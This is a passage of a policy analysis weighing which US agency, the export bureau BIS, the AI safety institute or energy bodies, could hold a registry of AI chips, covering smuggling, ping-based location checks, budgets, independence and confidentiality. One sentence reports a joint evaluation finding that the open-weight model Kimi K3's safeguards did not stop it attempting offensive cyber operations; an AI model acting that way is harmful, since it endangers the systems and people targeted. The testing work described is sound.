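Unlike the energy agencies' statisticians and the young AI safety institute, BIS has dealt with international inspectors for more than two decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to report on civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. In the United States, companies that handle more than set quantities of these chemicals declare their past and planned activities to BIS each year. BIS checks the forms and compiles them into a national declaration, which the State Department sends to the Organisation for the Prohibition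 of Chemical Weapons.

When the organization selects an American plant for inspection, BIS notifies the company and sends a team to accompany the inspectors. The team helps the company prepare, ensures that the inspectors get the access the treaty requires, and protects unrelated trade secrets. If the company refuses entry, the government can seek a warrant. A registry holder would have to do almost the same things if a treaty inspector wanted to see 23 randomly chosen chips.

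BIS does similar work under the US Additional Protocol, an agreement with the IAEA, in force since 2009, that extends reporting beyond nuclear material to activities that could support a nuclear program. Private companies outside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's system report to BIS on certain nuclear research, the manufacture of specialized equipment and some exports. The IAEA may ask to visit, again with a BIS team present, but the United States can withhold access for national security reasons.

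There are two objections to treating this as practice for a chip registry. First, a chemical plant stays in place and declares quantities of a substance, often in ranges, whereas a company can move a server to another state overnight. Second, international inspectors do much of the checking, while BIS collects complete forms and arranges the inspectors' access. BIS has not had to reconcile millions of individually numbered objects with manufacturers' sales records, and under the nuclear treaties other agencies keep the detailed accounts of uranium and plutonium.

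These objections concern BIS's lack of auditing experience, which hiring could remedy. The experience it already has is harder to acquire. BIS knows how to write a declaration form that a small company can fill in, bring foreign inspectors onto private property lawfully, and send industrial secrets abroad under treaty protections. The domestic law behind its chemical declarations also allows it to give the inspectors confidential information, so Congress could model a chip law on it.

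### Staff, money and smuggling

Convergence Analysis called BIS "severely underfunded" and doubted that it could enforce a chip registration policy without more money, which the president can't provide without Congress. Congress has since raised BIS's budget from $191 million in fiscal year 2025 to $235 million in 2026. The bureau has fewer than 600 employees, who license and police trade in items ranging from aircraft parts to software.

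About a dozen export control officers work abroad. They and visiting agents carry out end-use checks, going to the buyer to verify that the goods are there and in legitimate use. BIS reported about 1,500 such checks in fiscal 2023, for all controlled goods worldwide. As recently as 2024, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia, which includes four of the five countries subject to the new license requirement.

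*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls it indisputable that smugglers are diverting AI chips to China and other unauthorized countries, but says nobody knows exactly how many. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The median would be enough for more than 130 clusters the size of the hypothetical buyer's.

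A single case can be very large. Johnson mentions reports that an associate of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, about fifty times BIS's annual budget, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Inspecting even a modest cluster of 1,024 chips takes a whole working day at two minutes per chip. An inspector who never picks the same chip twice needs about 210 checks for a 90 percent chance of noticing that 10 chips are gone (Baker's formula gives 235 because it allows for repeats).

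Whether BIS has enough staff for a domestic registry depends mostly on the threshold. In 2024, BIS expected a threshold of 10^20 operations per second to cover at most 15 companies, though it also expected the number to grow. A small team could handle 15 companies. At the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, BIS would have to contact universities, hospitals and start-ups, and in its present form it could do little more than record their replies.

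### Checking location from a distance

Location verification might replace some of those inspections. CSET's researchers compared the available methods on how far their results can be verified, how accurate and secure they are, and whether regulators can repeat them. They favor a system based on "pings", backed by physical inspections. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies the chip, and the server measures how long the exchange takes.

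Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply after time *t* means that the chip is no farther away than

*d* = *ct* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers of it. If smugglers had taken the chip to Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometers away, the reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed one up. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, assuming nobody has extracted its key, while a slow one may only mean that the network is busy.

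CSET concludes that such a system is affordable, though not cheap, and would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. It would also cost less than physical inspections as the number of chips grows. But CSET warns that the method has serious shortcomings that policymakers have paid too little attention to. It recommends letting companies try different approaches before BIS decides whether to mandate one.

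Pings could fill in only part of a registry's location field. They can show that a chip is probably still in Malaysia, but not which data hall it is in, who owns it or who is using it. They would not flag a Chinese company renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip would be where it was supposed to be.

A ping is also useless unless someone knows where the chip should be. CSET therefore recommends that a single entity track every chip's intended location, even when the chip changes hands several times. This entity could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. Its records would make up a large part of a compute registry.

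CSET proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that receive the reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. Chip designers would otherwise be checking on their own customers. A third party would also make it harder for BIS to tamper with the results unnoticed, provided that the operator kept its own copy and an outside auditor could read it. The public would gain little if the operator depended on BIS for its certificate and gave its records only to BIS. BIS would still have to decide which failed pings to investigate and would need staff to investigate them in person.

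The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. As introduced, the bill would also allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of exported chips, listing each chip's location and current end user. That record would be close to a statutory registry at BIS, but it would omit chips that stay in the United States. When CSET published its report in September 2026, location verification was still a proposal.

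The Future of Life Institute wanted to start with reports from customers and require chip sellers to add location checks within a year. Convergence Analysis thought security features on the chips would be difficult to build and could probably be bypassed, and preferred paper registration. CSET's findings support combining paper registration with location checks. Investigators can use the paper record to see where a chip should be, and treat a failed location check as a sign that the chip's entry may be wrong.

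### Who directs the bureau

Independence is BIS's weakest point. Its head is an under secretary of commerce, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. The president can dismiss the under secretary, or the secretary of commerce above them, at any time. If either were privately told to leave a company's cluster out of the registry, the only protection would be that official's willingness to lose their job. Moving the registry to CAISI, the AI safety institute, would leave it under the same secretary.

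The Commerce Department also has an interest in selling chips. One of its agencies, the International Trade Administration, helps American companies find customers abroad, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered the department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. BIS's mission statement combines export control and treaty compliance with "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". If the department had promoted sales to a cloud company in Malaysia and the registry then showed that 5,000 of the company's chips were missing, the official who recorded the loss would also be documenting a failure of the department's sales policy. The Atomic Energy Commission's regulators faced a similar conflict before 1975, because the commission also promoted nuclear power.

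The government has also earned money from chip exports. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 there, with the government taking 25 percent. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in January 2026 the administration imposed a 25 percent tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to foreign buyers. That month, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed BIS's policy on some chip sales to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

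The money does not go into BIS's budget, so the bureau gains nothing directly by approving a sale. But its political superiors now have a financial reason to want the trade to continue, and would not welcome evidence that buyers were passing chips on to the Chinese military. Companies with pending license applications would also have reason to press BIS for favorable treatment in the registry. BIS could, however, threaten to refuse licenses to companies that failed to register, which neither of the other candidates could do.

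Trade diplomacy also affects the bureau's work. In September 2025 BIS applied its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates as well, which would have forced exporters to look closely at who owned their customers. It suspended the rule in November after a trade truce between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, and a year later extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. A registry holder needs that kind of ownership information regardless of trade negotiations with China.

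The most striking case is the remote access rule, which BIS announced as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. Agencies commonly consult the White House about major rules, but they rarely announce that others wrote them. This does not mean that anyone has falsified a record, and elected officials and their advisers are entitled to decide which exports need a license and how large a cluster must be before its owner has to register it. But BIS did not write its own most important rule of the year, so it is unlikely to resist if the same people want a registry entry changed.

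The Export Control Reform Act exempts much of the work of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review, and it lets BIS keep companies' information confidential. There are good reasons for both in export control, where companies given advance notice of a rule can rush to ship goods before it takes effect, but in a registry they would make it easier to hide a favor to a well-connected company.

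Closeness to the White House also has advantages. A company that ignores a letter from a statistical agency may hesitate to ignore one from a bureau that can cut it off from American technology with the National Security Council's support. BIS works with the Defense Department on licenses and has staff who can handle classified information. This matters because Baker found that intelligence agencies supplied most of the leads to secret nuclear sites, and they may well do the same for secret data centers. The IAEA advises that a national authority should sit high enough in government to get its way.

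This argument is strongest for smugglers, foreign buyers and companies reluctant to answer questions, all of which BIS already deals with. It does not help when the White House is pressing for a record to be changed. Intelligence agencies could also pass tips to a different registry holder with cleared staff, so BIS's access to intelligence is less of an advantage than its authority. To keep that authority and protect the entries, Congress could set up the registry as a separate office within BIS, give its head a fixed term, and let auditors outside the Commerce Department compare its files with manufacturers' sales records.

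## The AI safety institute

The export bureau knows a lot about who buys American chips abroad, but its officials rarely need to know what the chips are used for. An AI safety institute starts with that question. Its supporters can argue that it understands training runs, can tell whether a cluster matters for risk, and already works with the companies that build the largest models. These claims have some merit, but they mostly concern what a registry should cover and have very little to do with how to maintain it.

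The Biden administration set up the American institute as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). In the fall of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By then an executive order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

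### What model testers know about clusters

Testing a model doesn't require much knowledge of training. The tester gives a finished model a task, such as exploiting a software flaw, and records how far it gets, without needing to know how many chips the developer used. Some of the center's staff understand training, but they learned it in earlier jobs. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the center's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington and gives the example of Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead model alignment at OpenAI. Someone with that background could judge whether a company's account of what it does with 20,000 chips makes sense, but the center would lose that knowledge if a handful of people left.

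The claim about risk is stronger. The hypothetical buyer's 1,024 H100s would need nearly four months to reach the EU's training threshold, so an official looking only at training might rate the cluster as unimportant. But the buyer could also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its learned numbers, and run many copies of it. In July 2026 the center and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. According to Khanna (2026), a letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna to the commerce secretary, they found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. If one copy needed 16 chips, the buyer could run 64 copies at once. The people who tested the model are better placed to judge how much harm 64 copies could do than an export licensing officer is.

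That judgment helps a government decide whether to register clusters of 1,024 chips, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether the operator has 1,024 chips or 1,016.

The center already works with some of the companies a registry would cover, but few of the other organizations. In May 2026 it reached new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on testing models before release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Google and Microsoft also own some of the world's largest clusters, so the center would have contacts there. However, it deals with their model developers, and a registry holder would mostly deal with whoever keeps the server inventory. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. A registry would also have to cover resellers, landlords, universities and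 smaller firms like the one in the hypothetical sale, few of which have had a reason to talk to the center.

### The holder's tasks

The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties as voluntary agreements, evaluations of American and foreign models, security guidance and help with industry standards. The list does not include inventories or chip records.

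| Task of a registry holder | Closest work by institute staff | What they have not done |
|---|---|---|
| Define what the registry covers | Guidance on testing models | Set thresholds for chips or clusters |
| Compel declarations | Voluntary agreements with developers | Demand information under a legal duty |
| Reconcile records | None | Compare invoices, serial numbers and ownership |
| Inspect data halls | Tests of the models themselves | Count hardware on private property |
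| Protect secrets | Tests of unreleased models | Keep a register of hardware locations |
| Share with other agencies | Model evaluation for federal purchasing | Pass evidence of an offense to investigators |
| Work with foreign officials | Joint tests with the British institute | Escort treaty inspectors |

The center's best matches are in the last rows. NIST reports that the center has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to evaluate AI models at the purchasing stage. The center also knows how to handle a company's unreleased product. But NIST describes the evaluations the center leads as unclassified, so military clusters would probably need a separate register held elsewhere.

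Two of the center's duties would conflict with running a registry. It is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, which would be awkward if it might also have to fine the same companies. Its staff must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", but a treaty might require them to take a foreign inspector to a data center in Texas and help find 23 randomly chosen chips. Congress could change these duties, but until it did, the staff would have conflicting instructions.

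The center has lost influence even over definitions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that an executive order of June 2, 2026 authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to determine when a model becomes a "covered frontier model", which its developer can then choose to submit for review. The order also told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, according to Budd (2026), a letter from Republican senator Ted Budd to two White House officials. The president gave other agencies the lead on this work, although it is much closer to the center's skills than a chip inventory is.

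### Money and directors

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the center also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Counting half the loan, the center has about $15 million for the year, roughly 6 percent of BIS's budget.

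The center cannot afford the work it already has. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the center would need at least $84 million a year to carry out its AI readiness tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. IFP counts only the $15 million toward that sum. A registry would add to the expense. If an auditor cost $250,000 a year with salary, travel and support, ten would cost $2.5 million, a quarter of the annual appropriation. A director short of money would be tempted to put model testing ahead of the registry, much as the Atomic Energy Commission's regulators put reactor safety ahead of guarding bomb material.

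The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, four days into the job. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall took over that month and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a department official who described the appointment as interim from the start. Khanna, however, refers to press reports that the White House forced Fall out too. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

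Whatever the truth about Fall's departure, Burns's is enough to show that nothing protects a head of the center who refuses a private instruction to leave a company's cluster out of the registry. Burns had the expertise that a registry needs, but the connection to a developer that came with it made Burns easier to remove. This problem with hiring from industry is different from the usual worry about capture.

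### Publication and the White House

In June 2026 administration officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the new executive order. The Wall Street Journal first reported the pause, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes its story. On June 26 Budd asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible, arguing that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

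The halt was only partial. The center and the British institute published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July, and NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Journal's report. Khanna makes the narrower complaint that evaluations of Chinese models no longer include findings on propaganda and censorship. By December, NIST was inviting comments on the center's draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, and had released its advice on preparing for incidents during training.

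The center still publishes reports, but people outside it have been able to decide what it publishes. For a registry, that control matters more than the number of reports, because anyone who cannot see individual entries has to rely on published totals and error rates. An official who can withhold a model evaluation could presumably also withhold a table showing 5,000 missing chips.

The White House has since become more involved with the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in October that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center about six months earlier,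 around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

On November 8 the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), which carries the story, reports that critics fear political officials will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money.

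People who dislike this White House may give the second interpretation too little credit. The center badly needed more influence. When the administration imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, the center seems to have tested a model days before it went offline, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. Nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to listen to the center, so it gains from having an office near the president's staff.

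Keeping a registry is a different job from advising. The registry holder needs the White House to leave its entries alone, and an informal reporting line is particularly bad for that. If the law made the holder answer to the national cyber director, an auditor could ask for the director's written instructions, but an informal request leaves no such record. The move may therefore make the center worse at keeping records, though better at advising.

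### The bill to put the center into law

The center has no statute of its own. On June 18, 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give it one and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 a week later. That vote is the last action listed in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

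The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text that members worked from, would have the center measure AI risks, test models under voluntary agreements and help NIST develop voluntary standards. These could cover data center security and hardware security mechanisms. The director could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. But the bill does not require companies to report anything, and it explicitly denies the director regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority.

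Even the voluntary agreements would not cover most of the people a registry needs to include. They are open to organizations that have shown they can develop or evaluate the most important AI systems, which excludes dealers in used chips and landlords whose buildings house rented servers.

The confidentiality clause would be the biggest problem for a registry. The center would need a company's consent to publish what the company told it, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information to regulate the company's related activities. If a developer voluntarily gave the center a list of its chips, and staff noticed that 500 had disappeared after a shipment to Malaysia, the clause might well prevent BIS from acting on the list. Those terms are sensible for a company showing the government an unreleased model, but a registry run on them could not help catch smugglers.

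The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, which Congress would still have to appropriate. It lets the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside normal pay rules. Obernolte called the money insufficient. He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift the cap on experts, then withdrew both. According to Transformer, a House procedural rule kept the bill at the $20 million ceiling. Roll Call reports that Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, promised to keep working on the figure.

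The whole section would also expire five years after enactment. That is acceptable for a testing program, because the models it tests are obsolete by then, but some of the chips registered in the first year would still be running when the law lapsed.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan (2026), comes nearer to a reporting duty. It covers the center in the same title as rules for frontier developers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, large developers would have to hire licensed auditors and give them enough access to check the developers' safety frameworks, and the auditors would report to the center. The draft would authorize $100 million and move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The center would then have some practice in receiving mandatory reports, though these would concern model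 safety. Transformer judged in July that a dispute over overriding state laws had all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress.

### London and Brussels

The UK AI Security Institute is what the American center might look like with more money. The Associated Press puts the center's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget, while Transformer says the British institute gets almost six times the center's $15 million. Both comparisons imply a British budget of about $80 million to $90 million a year. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

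The money seems to have produced results. OpenAI's published safety information on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. The institute also has influence in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director. Ties to the prime minister have apparently helped the institute, which supports the more favorable reading of CAISSI's move toward the White House.

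The two are legally similar. British ministers set up the institute in 2023 without an act of Parliament, inside what is now the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no direct regulatory powers, so it could not require a company in Manchester to declare 1,024 chips. Its budget would pay for a team of auditors, but Parliament would have to create the requirements for them to enforce.

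The EU AI Office has legal powers, but for a different purpose. It is part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself and require access to it, including the source code. A provider that refuses, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these powers.

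The AI Office can request information about computing only as it relates to a model. The provider's documentation must cover the computing resources used in training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy use. If a provider reported 2 × 10^25 operations over 100 days, the AI Office could calculate that the run needed the equivalent of about 2,300 H100s, on the same assumptions as the four-month figure for the hypothetical buyer. These figures would not show where the chips were, who owned them or how many more the provider had. If the figures looked false, the AI Office could probably ask for records of the chips used in that run, since it would need them to judge compliance.

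The AI Office has no similar power over a company that only owns chips. The act covers providers that put models on the European market, wherever they are based, so the office can question a Californian developer about a training run in Texas. But it cannot use Article 91 to demand a chip list from a data center in Frankfurt that rents servers to banks and provides no model. Its right to evaluate a model also does not include a right to enter the building and count the hardware. The EU would need a new law to create a registry of the chips in its territory, because the office's current powers apply only to companies that provide models.

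### Goodwill or a legal duty

The main argument against having an institute hold the registry is that it could lose its access to models. Developers let CAISI test unreleased systems because it takes little effort and may turn up a flaw they can fix before customers find it. The center cannot punish them for what it sees. If it could also fine a developer millions of dollars for failing to declare chips, the developer's lawyers would want to review every conversation with its testers, and some companies might stop inviting them in. There are only about five frontier labs, so the center would lose about a fifth of them if one withdrew. The House bill bars governments from using companies' information against them, evidently because of this danger.

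The counterargument is that a legal duty removes the need for goodwill. Providers must send the Commission their training figures whether or not they want to cooperate. A chip registry depends even less on goodwill than model testing does, because an inspector checking a serial number needs only a right of entry and someone to unlock the door, while an evaluator may need the developer's engineers to explain how a model works and how to get the most out of it.

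Some developers also say they would accept legal requirements. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that the center evaluate every frontier model before release, and Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block models that failed. These proposals make it hard to argue that every legal duty would drive the companies away, although a company that asks for model tests may not accept inspections of its data centers.

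OpenAI's proposal also shows how a duty can have little effect. Khan points out that the center could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The requirement would bind companies only as far as the center had the staff to keep up. A registry has the same problem if declarations count as accepted after 30 days even when nobody has read them. Khan also criticizes the plan for the center to develop its methods with the companies it measures. The government could acquire the access, methods and talent itself, but until it does, it depends on the developers, whatever the law requires of them.

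The reply therefore works for the registry but not for the rest of the institute. If Congress made chip declarations compulsory and left model testing voluntary, a developer fined over its chips could retaliate by refusing the next test. Congress could prevent this by making testing compulsory too. The center would then be a regulator with two large jobs, and it would need inspectors, lawyers and an appeals process as well as scientists. That might be a good agency to have, but it would have little in common with CAISI except its subject.

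A smaller risk is that no company withdraws but the center becomes lenient, because its staff would know that pressing a company about missing chips could mean their colleagues lose early access to its next model. This could happen without any threat from the company, and outsiders would find it very hard to detect.

### Reading the records without holding them

As a compromise, the institute could write the registry's technical definitions and read its entries, while another body collects the declarations and enforces the law. This would use the institute staff's knowledge of computing clusters without giving them collection and enforcement work, which they have never done.

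The institute would draw up a table that converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents and propose rules for when separate groups of chips count as one cluster. NIST has related experience from drafting its *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which it published for comment in 2026. The House Science Committee has also approved a bill that would have NIST improve how data centers measure their energy use. NIST's guidance is not binding by itself, so the registry's holder would have to adopt the definitions as regulations after public comment.

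The holder would then send the institute each cluster's entry without the serial numbers. Suppose the threshold were 500 chips and an operator declared eight clusters of 120 in separate buildings. A records clerk would see eight small clusters, but an engineer at the institute might notice that the links between the buildings were fast enough for all 960 chips to train one model. The engineer could then advise the holder to treat them as a single cluster above the threshold. A few engineers could do this work, so it would fit even within the House bill's limit of 15 experts.

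However, this arrangement would leave the definitions to an agency that has little protection from political pressure. Officials who wanted to spare a favored company could ask the institute to omit that company's own chip design from the table. The omission would at least be visible, unlike a deleted entry. The law should therefore require the institute to publish its definitions and its reasons for them. The House bill lets the director decide whether to publish the center's evaluations, and the events of June 2026 suggest that this is not enough.

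Developers might also object that the people testing their models could see the size of their clusters. The institute could respond by letting its engineers read registry entries but keeping anything a developer says during a model test out of the registry. The House bill restricts what governments may do with information that companies give the center, but it does not stop the center from reading another agency's records.

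## Energy statisticians and grid regulators

Energy authorities can learn that a large data center exists even if its owner never files a form about chips, because the owner needs a grid connection or a power plant. This is the best reason to consider an energy body as the registry holder, since an institute that relies on registry entries can study only declared clusters. But "energy regulator" is an imprecise name for this candidate. In the United States, five kinds of body share the work, and the one that plans to survey data centers is a statistics agency with no regulatory role.

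### Who does what

The Department of Energy is a cabinet department that sets energy policy and owns a network of national laboratories. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) is its statistics agency. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has five members and regulates interstate power transmission and wholesale electricity markets. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces grid reliability standards under FERC's oversight. State utility commissions regulate the prices and service of most of the utilities that supply homes and businesses.

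| Body | What it can learn about a data center | When |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Plans for projects on its land or with its money | When a developer applies |
| EIA | Yearly electricity use, on-site generators | Months after the year ends |
| FERC | Disputes over connections and who pays for them | When a utility or grid operator files a case |
| NERC | Size and electrical behavior of the largest sites | In forecasts, or after a disturbance |
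| State commission | Special contracts, the utility's demand forecast | Usually before construction |

The local utility has better records than any of these bodies, including the customer's application, contract and meter readings. An energy body that held the registry would get much of its information from utilities.

A data center that buys from its local utility is a retail customer, so its contract usually falls under state authority. FERC mostly regulates the companies that generate and transmit the power. It does not regulate the wholesale market on Texas's main grid, which has few links to the rest of the country. NERC's reliability standards do apply there.

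### Asking for power before buying chips

A developer typically asks a utility for power years before a data center opens. The application gives the location, the maximum demand in megawatts and the requested start date. If a developer applies in 2026 for 100 megawatts for a data center opening in 2029, the chips it will use may not exist yet, and the developer may have no tenant. A registry holder could record the site and its maximum demand, but would have to leave the chip model, owner and operator blank.

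Early notice is still valuable. Under current safeguards rules, a state tells the IAEA about a new nuclear plant when it decides to build, so inspectors can plan for it. A registry holder with a list of connection requests could write to each developer before the first server arrived.

But many of these requests never lead to a building. Developers may apply to several utilities for one project and build wherever they get power first. In July 2025 Ohio's commission approved a rate plan that made large new data centers served by AEP Ohio pay for at least 85 percent of the power they had requested, whether they used it or not. The utility's list of proposed projects then shrank from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes similar measures emerging elsewhere. A 2025 Texas law makes developers of the largest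 sites disclose duplicate requests within the state.

Regulators do not always know what happened to a project after it requested a grid connection. In October 2026 the Department of Energy told FERC that continuously tracking whether projects open, shrink or are cancelled would help assign costs to the right customers. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) covers the filing, which concerned PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. A compute registry built on connection requests would need the same kind of tracking to remove sites that were never built.

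### Form EIA-872

On November 27, 2026, the EIA proposed an annual Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, Form EIA-872. It would cover every American data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), which covers the Federal Register notice, reports an expected 1,400 respondents, who would spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on the form, or almost nine hours each. In that time, a respondent could gather a year of meter readings and equipment data but could hardly check thousands of serial numbers.

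The notice describes the subject as "energy consumption and energy-related physical and operational characteristics" but lists no questions, so it does not commit the EIA to asking about chips or AI. The best guide to the eventual form is a set of voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. For these studies, EIA (2026) identified 196 companies to question about energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, cooling and "server metrics".

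Server metrics are the only topic on that list that comes close to covering chips. The phrase could mean the number of servers or how busy they are. Either would help a registry holder judge a declaration, but neither would show who owns the servers. A server count would also mix servers that have AI chips with those that don't.

The notice also leaves open whether companies would have to answer. In a letter of April 9, 2026, EIA told senators that it was using voluntary pilots to test questions for a mandatory survey, which it planned to develop afterwards. The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 gives it the power to require information from businesses engaged in energy supply or "major energy consumption", and a data center that uses as much electricity as a small city presumably qualifies.

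The comment period closes on January 26, 2027. The White House's Office of Management and Budget must then approve the form under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires agencies to justify the burden of their questions and hear objections. The first survey, planned for 2027, would collect data for 2026, so chips installed in January 2026 could go unreported for more than a year. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues calls for an update every 90 days.

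The hypothetical buyer of 1,024 used H100s would have 128 servers that can draw about 10 kilowatts each, or 1.3 megawatts together. That would exceed the 1-megawatt threshold if their hall counted as a separate facility. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the definition of a facility covers separate buildings and clearly marked-off areas that house computing equipment, and also campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. If the landlord filed one form for the whole building, the buyer's chips would be counted only as part of the building's total.

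### Three measures that rely on utilities and the grid

Three other measures would bring in information through utilities or grid rules.

| Measure | Threshold | Who reports or must comply | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's large load registry | 50 megawatts | Utilities report their customers | FERC has approved it |
| NERC's computing load standards | 50 megawatts, connected at 100 kilovolts or more | Large computing sites | Before FERC |
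| Revised Form EIA-861 | EIA has still to set the details | Utilities | The president signed the act on December 3 |

Aton (2026) reports in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* that in July 2026 the grid operator PJM proposed a registry of large power users that it could cut off during shortages. FERC has since approved a requirement that utilities report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a large load registry, according to 商傳媒. Being able to cut users off gives PJM good reason to keep the megawatt figures accurate, since an error could leave it short of power in an emergency. The threat of being cut off also gives developers a reason to split their projects to stay below the threshold.

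A 50-megawatt site could hold about 50,000 H100s, or half the computing capacity that triggered reporting under the 2023 executive order. The list might therefore include nearly every cluster in PJM's region large enough to require reporting under the order. It would miss the hypothetical buyer, whose servers use less than 3 percent of 50 megawatts.

NERC is concerned about how data centers behave when something goes wrong on the grid. In July 2024, a power line fault in Northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost at once, cutting demand on the grid by about 1,500 megawatts. Operators had to act quickly to keep the voltage from rising too high. According to Maksimov's *Information Is Power* (2026), NERC issued its rarest level of alert on May 4, 2026, citing the behavior of data center loads as a direct threat to reliability.

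NERC has also filed proposed standards for large computing loads with FERC, which can approve them or send them back. Federal law subjects all users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid to approved reliability standards. NERC could therefore deal with a large data center without going through its utility, and could audit the site and propose fines. But those powers serve reliability. A standard might require an operator to show that its servers will ride out a voltage dip, but NERC would have a hard time arguing that reliability depended on their serial numbers.

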